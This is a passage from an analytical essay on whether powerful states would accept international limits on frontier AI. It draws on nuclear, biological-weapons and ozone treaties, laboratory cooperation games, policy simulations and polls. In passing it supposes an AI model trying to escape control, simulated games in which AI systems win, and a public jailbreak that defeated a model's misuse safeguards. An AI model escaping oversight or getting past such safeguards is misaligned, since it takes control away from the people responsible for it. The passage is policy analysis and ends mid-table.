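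Benefit sharing is therefore more promising for middling and poor countries than for China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main models in China as of January 2025, so access would be a real concession. But Chinese models are only months behind, so access would give China little that it couldn't expect to have soon anyway. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant, it might share benefits with a rival to reassure it that its basic interests were safe. China would then have more to gain from such an offer, but also more reason to doubt that the United States would keep its word.

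### What a leading AI company would gain

Vaccine companies got subsidised sales to people who could not otherwise have bought vaccines, early information about demand and some credit for saving lives, while their prices in rich countries stayed the same. Other companies have also found it useful to work with Gavi. Unilever, which sells soap, put €2.9 million into a campaign promoting vaccination and handwashing with soap, and Gavi matched the sum. Klabbers thinks Gavi would probably not have paid for the campaign's material without the partnership.

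An AI company could hope for similar benefits. A public fund might pay for schools and clinics in poor countries to use its models, and people who learned on them might remain customers. The company would want to prevent cheap accounts from being resold in rich countries, which is harder with software than with refrigerated vaccines. Critics would also ask, as they did about Pfizer, whether donors were paying the company for something it planned to do anyway. That criticism would be harder for large AI companies to answer, because they already sell almost everywhere.

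None of this would give a company much reason to limit its most advanced work. The pneumococcal contracts capped the price of one product in markets where the companies earned little, and did not restrict what they could develop. An AI company that paused training could lose its position in its main markets. Gavi's five-year budget is about $10 billion, while American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, so a fund on Gavi's scale could not compensate them for stopping.

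A joint buyer of AI services might be able to win a smaller concession by insisting that outside experts test a model before it buys. UNICEF purchases only vaccines that meet the WHO's quality standards, so a manufacturer that wants the contract has to submit to the WHO's checks. AI companies that wanted the joint buyer's business would likewise have a commercial reason to accept testing, even if their own governments did not require it. The leading companies could still decline if the contracts were small, and would be more likely to if the testers asked to see their newest models before release.

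## Agreements that restrained the powerful: nuclear weapons and ozone

The members of Intelsat, CERN and Gavi built or bought things they wanted. A limit on AI training would require the leading states and companies to stop doing something they are good at and expect to gain from. Governments have tried to agree on similar limits for atomic bombs, biological weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The results vary a lot, and in some of the successes the strongest parties gave up less than it seems.

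### The leader's offer of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, manage every dangerous atomic plant and do all research on atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how once this system was working, according to his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

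Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A survey of uranium and other resources, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on the bomb, with all stocks destroyed within three months |
| Later steps | The United States gives up its bombs and production secrets | Committees under the Security Council organise exchanges of information and check compliance |
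| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |
| If the other side backs out halfway | The Soviet Union has revealed its resources, and the United States still has its bombs | The United States has no bombs, and Soviet work may continue unseen |

Each plan required the other side to take the first irreversible step. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the American freedom to stop partway as a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made a similar complaint at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow,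 called the Soviet plan "thoroughly disingenuous" because it obscured the question of inspection.

In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the proposals. A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

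American officials also overestimated their lead. Many thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949. If the government had believed them, it would have had a stronger reason to trade its monopoly before losing it.

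*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals won't accept AI proposals that lock in one country's advantage. China could raise the same objection to a freeze on computing power.

### What the superpowers kept

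The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required much less of the strongest states. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, but they can keep their own and build more. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. American intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build a bomb, and China's first test, in October 1964, raised fears that India and Japan would follow. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. It saw the nuclear force that the United States planned to share with its NATO allies as a step towards a German bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation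 Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, President Kennedy told Soviet foreign minister Gromyko that one purpose of the force was to make it harder for the Germans to demand weapons of their own.

*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes how the two governments settled this between 1964 and 1966. The United States dropped the shared force but kept its existing arrangements, under which allied troops trained to use American nuclear weapons in a war. According to Alberque (2017), the two powers then wrote the treaty's central articles together so that these arrangements would remain legal. Both governments got something they cared about without having to scrap any warheads.

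McDonnell compares the NPT's success with two failures. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, and the Soviet Union refused within two weeks. A halt to nuclear tests that began in 1958 lasted nearly three years, despite constant doubts about whether anyone could verify a permanent ban. It ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. McDonnell concludes that nuclear cooperation works best when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders look years ahead and cheating is hard to hide. Three cases are limited evidence for a general rule, but the finding fits well with the theory of repeated games. The NPT met the first condition unusually well because it did not change the balance of power between the superpowers.

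Countries without nuclear weapons had to settle for help with civilian nuclear power, some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons, and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. That promise has no deadline or numerical targets. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) shows that the joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 had neither a disarmament article nor agreed language on inspections, and that both were added after months of talks with allies and non-aligned states such as Mexico. Italian officials still complained of second-class status. India refused to sign because, with China and Pakistan on its borders, it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

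At first the treaty ran for only 25 years, so the weaker members could refuse to renew it unless the nuclear powers disarmed. They lost that leverage in 1995, when the United States secured an unconditional and indefinite extension. *A subtle call to greatness* describes this as outmanoeuvring a large majority of the world's states. Many of those states later wrote their own treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone. It has 95 signatories, according to Finke, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

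Since 1968, only Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later gave them up. Researchers disagree about how much of this restraint is due to the treaty, because many members never wanted a bomb. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation because the superpowers colluded to coerce the holdouts. The superpowers could do this only because most states complied willingly. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives more weight to what leaders needed to stay in power at home. Both explanations can be true, and neither requires the superpowers to have restrained themselves.

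### Inspectors and vetoes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, with 13 seats reserved for those with advanced nuclear technology. If the board finds a violation, it can refer the country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the agency itself can only supply information. The five recognised nuclear powers are also the five countries with a veto in the Council, so each can block action against itself or an ally.

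In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. Inspections then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal lifted them in return for limits on the programme and close monitoring. This monitoring could not keep the United States, the most powerful party, in the deal. It left in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran later began to exceed the limits.

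An AI agency that followed this pattern might appeal to the United States and China because it would do little to restrain them. They could agree much more easily to keep dangerous models out of other countries' hands than to slow their own AI development.

The superpowers eventually accepted limits on their arsenals. Under the START treaties, the first of which they signed in 1991, each side cut its long-range weapons and let the other's inspectors in. But they had far more warheads than they needed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and that AI has no such obvious plateau. The arrangement has also proved fragile. Russia halted inspections under the last of these treaties, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty has since expired, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects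 and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race that includes China.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons for strong and weak states alike. The United States gave up little by signing, since it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones.

The convention has no inspectorate, and members mostly rely on governments' own reports. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which defectors revealed. Boris Yeltsin, as Russian president, later admitted the violation. According to Finke, no member has ever withdrawn from the convention. This is weak evidence of compliance, because a state that can cheat undetected has little reason to leave.

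Inspections might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme sooner, or they might have kept the Soviet Union from signing. They are possible for a technology with many civilian uses. The later Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors to factories, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining it. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information. AI companies would have at least as much proprietary information to protect.

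### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. It fought regulation for years, though it promised in 1975 to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were harmful.

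The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned this into a near-total ban. DuPont had supported international limits since September 1986, but it was still refusing to stop production on 4 March 1988, when its chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

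Profit alone does not explain why DuPont stopped resisting restrictions on CFCs, although it is a common explanation. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, few companies could make them, and DuPont had a large research budget. European producers suspected that the Americans wanted a ban to sell replacements. But DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded, and in 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market would pay for them. That suggests DuPont expected to profit from substitutes only once governments had restricted CFCs.

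Fear of American rules fits the timing of the first step better. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but European companies kept selling them. An environmental group then sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the settlement required the agency to decide in 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. DuPont therefore had reason to want its European rivals held to the same limits.

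New scientific evidence seems to explain the second step. British researchers had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but nobody had established its cause when the treaty was signed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks did not rely on the hole. On 15 March 1988, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere and linked the losses to CFCs. DuPont announced its phase-out nine days later.

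The American government had an even simpler reason to act. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol's cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits over many decades, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, or about $65 for every dollar spent. In Barrett's pollution example, each cut cost a country 5 and brought it only 2. The United States therefore had little reason to defect from the treaty, whatever other countries did.

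Other countries had more reason to stay out, but the treaty made joining more attractive. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later stopped selling to them. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990, members also agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of switching away from CFCs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, as both soon did. Rich and poor countries each hold seven seats on the fund's committee, and decisions need a majority of both groups. Barrett doubts that side payments alone can sustain a treaty, but these payments were small compared with the donors' gains, and the trade limits made staying out costly.

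A leading AI company could support international limits, as DuPont did, if it came to expect strict rules at home. But it would have more to lose, since CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, while frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Frontier models also have no obvious substitute that offers the same abilities without the danger, unless safety research produces one.

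### Do shocks move the powerful?

Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Finke argues that strong beliefs about the danger of nuclear war also made states more willing to accept intrusive measures such as IAEA inspections.

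The Cuban missile crisis clearly helped, but by speeding up test ban talks that had begun in 1958. The NPT came almost six years after the crisis and owed at least as much to China's bomb and the German question. The Soviet Union also responded to the crisis by building many more missiles. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, think the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. In an ISSF roundtable, the historian Leopoldo Nuti likewise emphasises parity, along with Soviet concern about West Germany. On this view, the missile build-up contributed as much to the treaty as the fear caused by the crisis.

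A shock can also make a technology more attractive. The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded many Americans that the world needed international control of atomic energy, and it persuaded Stalin to speed up his own bomb program. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid, it might likewise increase support for international control while showing every government what such a system could do to its enemies.

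Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study, expect rapid progress on global AI rules only after a crisis. They compare three earlier ones:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** hit all the major economies at once. Finance ministries and central banks already had the powers and contacts they needed, and governments agreed on stricter capital rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers.
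- **WannaCry**, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in a day in May 2017. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally.
- **COVID-19** killed more than seven million people by official counts. Governments argued over its origin, competed for vaccines and built hardly any lasting system for the next pandemic.

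Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most useful when it harms all the major powers equally, its cause is clear, people trust the experts, and institutions that can act already exist. These conditions are plausible, but three cases chosen for their variety cannot show how much each condition matters. They also credit WannaCry with clarifying which cyberattacks states regard as unacceptable, but the UN norms they cite date from 2015, two years before the attack. None of the three crises led a great power to give up a military advantage.

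An AI crisis might well harm some countries more than others. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in the United States, each government could blame the other's companies or secrecy. An AI failure that hit banks around the world would probably do more to encourage cooperation, because it would harm both countries.

The study recommends drafting treaties in advance. Its example is a 2016 amendment covering hydrofluorocarbons, which was added to the Montreal Protocol because these chemicals had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments were ready to agree, and this sped up the final negotiations.

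### A draft treaty for the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They accept that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

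The draft would also restrict research on better training methods, because otherwise AI could keep improving under a fixed limit. This restriction goes well beyond the treaties on nuclear weapons or ozone, which mostly control materials and products. It would be hard to enforce, since a few people can test an idea on chips that nobody needs to register.

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Neither could easily outvote the other on a council of two, which should make joining more acceptable to both. Each could also use its own intelligence services to check on the other. Other countries would sign in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. They would be in a similar position to the non-nuclear states in 1968, except that this time the United States and China would be giving something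 up too.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would require the United States to give up its technological lead, cost its companies money and risk exposing secrets during inspections. They offer no side payment in return. Their case depends on persuading both governments that superintelligence could kill everyone, and they argue that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable. A president who accepted that argument might sign, but one who put the risk at 1% would see the treaty as requiring the leading country to give up the most, which is how critics in Washington saw the Baruch Plan.

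### Relaxing the limits and leaving

A government might accept a limit more readily if it knew when the limit would end. Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out what would make it safe to allow larger training runs. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed its members to study the ozone layer. Montreal required cuts two years later. Unlike the ozone cuts, the AI limits would apply from the start, and only the conditions for relaxing them would come later. If the members could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the deal by two years or end it.

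Good conditions for lifting the limits are hard to write. A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the last year before it preparing to race. Members could wait until AI had caused no serious incidents for some time, but someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause one. They could also require a model that resists misuse. In one test that Finke describes, hired attackers spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten harmful tasks. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days.

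Most arms treaties also let a member leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. This matters most to a strong state, because it has the best alternative to the treaty. In an example with invented numbers, a strong state and a weaker partner each gain 1 from an agreement if all goes well. There is a 30% chance that the strong state comes to regret joining, perhaps because a new government thinks the danger was exaggerated. In that case, the strong state loses 4 if it has to stay. If it can leave at once, it loses nothing, but the partner, which has closed its laboratories, loses 3. If it has to give notice before leaving, it loses 1, and the partner also loses only 1 because it has time to prepare.

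| Exit terms | Strong state expects | Partner expects |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Immediate exit | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 |
| Exit after notice | 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 |

The strong state won't sign an agreement it can't leave, and its partner won't sign if the strong state can leave immediately, but both will sign if there is a suitable notice period. Finke's four-month notice period might let members stay ahead of an outsider, but a partner that had sent its researchers home could need much longer to recover.

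An exit clause also affects what countries do while they are still members. In 1968, as governments were finishing the NPT, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", leave and quickly build a bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Members of an AI treaty could similarly install chips and train staff for permitted uses, then leave when they were ready. Other members who expected this would do the same, and if the treaty collapsed, the race that followed could be faster than the one the treaty had stopped.

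Even a superpower can face consequences for leaving a treaty. When the United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972, Russia abandoned START II, a warhead-reduction agreement that had not yet taken effect. But Russia could not make the United States stay, and the American government evidently thought leaving was worth the consequences.

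Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a doubtful model. Its members could not give notice of withdrawal for most of the time it was in force, but several broke its limits during that time. Japan gave notice in 1934 and was free to build what it liked from the end of 1936.

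## Laboratory games, policy simulations and opinion surveys

Experimenters can run the same game many times and change one condition, which is impossible with real negotiations such as the 1946 talks, where we can't test whether a fairer plan would have persuaded Stalin. However, the players in these experiments risk only a few dozen euros.

### Paying to avoid a loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund that was supposed to prevent dangerous climate change. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability they knew from the start.

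| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each player keeps if all pay €2 a round | Each player expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk were right not to pay. The result at 90% is worrying because half of the groups still failed, even though paying was clearly better. A government that puts the risk from AI at 10% is not necessarily in the same position as the players who faced a 10% risk, because they could lose only the money they had left. If a catastrophe would do far more harm than a pause, a 10% risk could be reason enough to pause.

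### When nobody knows where the danger begins

These players knew that €120 would make them safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg examined what happens without that knowledge. When players knew where the danger point was, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where it was, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

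*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by the same researchers, varied the size of the uncertainty. Each of the ten players in a group had €20 in savings and €11 to spend on chips. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. With the danger point at 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6.

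Suppose the group is on course for exactly 150 and one player withholds a €1 chip. If the danger point is known to be 150, that player saves €1 and loses €15.05. If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only about 1%. Withholding it then costs the player about €0.15 in expected losses and €0.05 in lost income, so the player gains, and so does everyone else who does the same. The table applies this calculation to each version of the game, with the success rates that Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

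| Danger point | Expected cost of dropping one €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed roughly where the cost of dropping a chip fell below €1, as the theory predicts.

This is discouraging for agreements on AI, because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before people lost control of it. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set very different thresholds. Two governments could agree that a catastrophe is possible, yet each could think that its own next training run will probably not cause it. A treaty could set an exact ceiling, but going slightly over it would add only slightly to the danger. Fear of catastrophe would therefore not be enough to prevent cheating,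 and other members would have to deter it.

Better science might narrow the range. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a narrower range would help, using 240 people at an Australian university in groups of six, with $40 each. A group that missed the target lost 90% of its remaining money. When players knew the target was $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three of ten paid in at least $120. Other groups began with the same wide range but received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing it to $84–156 hardly helped, with four of ten groups reaching $120. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised the number to seven, although with so few groups the improvement could be due to chance. Only two of those ten groups paid in the $132, or $22 per player, that would have guaranteed reaching the target.

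For AI, an early warning might be a serious accident or a test showing that a model had tried to escape control. It is hard to imagine anyone using either one to locate the danger point to within 10%.

### Rich players and poor players

Powerful states would enter an AI agreement with far more resources than other states. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) adapted Milinski's game to study unequal players. It put 240 German students into groups of six and set the chance of loss at 50%. A computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the poor players had €28 when they began making their own choices and the rich had €40. Some groups could also make non-binding pledges, twice during the game, about how much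 they would pay.

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Early contributions by the rich mattered a lot. In the first round in which they had a choice, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Successful groups ended up sharing the total cost about equally, while in failing groups the poor paid €18.17 each and the rich €12.83. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more. But the poor do not always hold back when the rich do. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a later experiment with the same kind of game, found that poorer players contributed a disproportionate share.

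This may be weak evidence that the United States should make the first concession, because a state that slows its AI work first could lose the lead that made its concession valuable. In the game, a rich player who paid an extra €2 was still rich, and the poor players could not use the money to overtake anyone.

The equal groups without pledges also show how sensitive these games are to their design. Half of them succeeded at a 50% risk, compared with only one in ten of Milinski's groups. The computer's early payments may explain much of the difference. After three rounds each player had €34 left, so paying nothing more was worth €17 on average, while paying €2 in each remaining round would leave €20. In Milinski's version the two choices were worth the same at the start.

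Non-binding talk helps in other versions of the game too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that even culturally mixed groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected, though committed free riders did not change their behaviour. According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski accepts that real negotiations are more complicated but is convinced that such games capture the basic interaction. That seems fair for the incentives but less convincing for the success rates, because negotiators, unlike student players, answer to ministries, industries and voters.

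### A race for a prize

The games above are all about climate change. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. In each round, a player moved one step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely, which also brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner who had developed unsafely could then lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

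A player in this game can gain a lot by cheating a little, which is the temptation that Armstrong and colleagues described. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe gets 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If the player develops unsafely just once, the total before any setback is 110.4 points. Even at the highest risk level, the chance of losing that total is only 10% (90% divided by nine), so the player expects about 99 points.

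Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, but the rival's last move did. When two players were level, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe.

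The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were further ahead tended to play more safely when both players had just been safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. These findings were also exploratory, as the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, funded Han's work.

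The players could not negotiate a slowdown, so the experiment tested the pressure to race, not whether an agreement would relieve it. Each player's risk-taking also endangered only that player, whereas an AI system that escaped human control could harm careful and careless companies alike. That shared danger might make real developers more cautious, or it might make caution seem pointless if their rivals are careless.

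### Officials in the room

Policy simulations use people closer to the real decisions, but experimenters lose most of their control. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the path to very powerful AI, usually four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and large technology companies. Its developers published their conclusions in 2024, after 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes their finding that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms", which emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes attacked whoever was ahead to stop them deploying their most powerful systems.

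In the games, American firms and the American government often disagreed over AI weapons and settled by trading policies or resources, which amounts to a side payment. But the developers relied on facilitators' observations rather than a tally of outcomes, so it is hard to say how often rivals cooperated. They also designed the game around a race, partly to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, so a race was to be expected.

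RAND has run the largest programme of this kind. According to RAND's Rich Girven, it had held 52 sessions by October 2025, using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent a combined 1,400-plus hours playing, which is about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario most directly relevant to a deal with China. Participants in six sessions acted as advisers to the American president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

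Participants' recommendations depended on their fears. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if the government had to cut short its normal procedures. These results are consistent with the models' predictions. But all the participants were advising the American side, and there was no Chinese team to accept or reject an offer.

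RAND has used a similar format for crises in which AI has already done damage. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four sessions of a simulated National Security Council committee. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, had 119 participants, including senior officials, respond to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a one-day exercise in the spring of 2025 with the think tank CIGI, whose *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately. The exercises give officials practice that some may remember in a real crisis, but it is unclear whether they would take the same risks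 with real careers and real rivals.

The organisers' assumptions can determine a game's result. In one game based on the AI Futures Project's exercise, the American leadership was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and humanity kept control easily. In another, China's leadership had those qualities instead, but less leverage over the other players, and the AI systems won. Two games are weak evidence, but they fit the view that a pause needs the leading state's support.

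### What people tell pollsters

Polls include far more people than simulations do, but require much less of each participant. Roussel and colleagues report that in polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, 64% of Americans said that it should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result, so the institute's sponsorship is unlikely to explain all of it.

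The statement's wording is a bigger problem. Few people want an uncontrollable machine, and it does not mention the downsides of a delay or whether China would stop too. Someone could agree with the statement and still oppose a treaty that let foreign inspectors into American data centres. Similarly, in Tavoni's game, players' support for the principle that the rich should pay more depended on whether they were rich themselves.

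Roussel and colleagues also cite 2023 polls in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction and about 60% supported a six-month pause. The three figures come from different questions, so they do not show whether concern is growing. The pause question is the closest to a real policy, and its result is about the same as the 2025 figure.

Finke finds public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that data for most countries are sparse. American survey answers are a poor guide to what Chinese citizens would accept, let alone Chinese leaders, who do not face competitive national elections. In the United States, public support could widen the range of treaties that the Senate would approve, unless lobbying by AI companies outweighed it.

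People may also mean what they say and not act on it. Hurlstone and colleagues review several experiments in which players proposed a group target, pledged individual contributions and then paid. When the danger point was certain, proposals, pledges and payments matched closely. When it was uncertain, players pledged less than their proposals required and then paid less than they had pledged.

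## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have been making pledges about AI since 2023. The pledges that the United States and China have made or refused to make are more direct evidence of what powerful states will accept than laboratory games, where a broken pledge costs the other students a few euros.

Most of the early pledges came from summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks, but China did not join them. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments and organisations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed this time, but Britain refused, as did the United States, which had changed president three weeks earlier. None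 of these texts was binding, so the burden of complying can hardly explain why some governments did not sign.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds its parties, and the United States signed it under President Biden. But it doesn't cover national security, and it lets each government choose how to apply it to private companies. A limit on frontier AI would have to cover both national security uses and private companies.

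The main arrangements since then are much looser.

| Arrangement | Members | Main promise | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
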